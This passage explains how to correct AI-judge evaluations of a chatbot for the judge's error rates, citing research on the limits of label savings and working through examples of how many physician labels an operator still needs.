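Here t is the share of acceptable answers that the panel accepts, and f is the share of unacceptable answers that it accepts. If the panel accepts 80% of all answers, t is 95% and f is 40%, the true share of acceptable answers is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%.

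The estimates of t and f are uncertain, especially when they come from few labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes this uncertainty in a statistical test of whether a model is good enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human labels alone, but only under some conditions.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

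The correlation c between the AI verdicts and the correct ones limits how many labels the panel can save. With an unlimited supply of AI verdicts, the best standard correction reduces the number of labels needed to 1 − c² times the original number. Suppose a chatbot's answers are acceptable 90% of the time and the panel's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the panel rejects every unacceptable answer and wrongly rejects another 10% of all answers. Then c² is 0.44, so the operator still needs 56 labels for every 100 it would need without the panel. A more typical panel, which accepts 95% of acceptable answers and rejects 60% of unacceptable ones, is right slightly more often, but the operator would still need 71 labels for every 100.

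A panel that is more accurate than the chatbot can save more physician labels. If its verdicts were right 95% of the time, the operator might need only 37 labels. But if the chatbot may be as good as its judges, the operator should plan for at least half the physician labels it would need without the panel.
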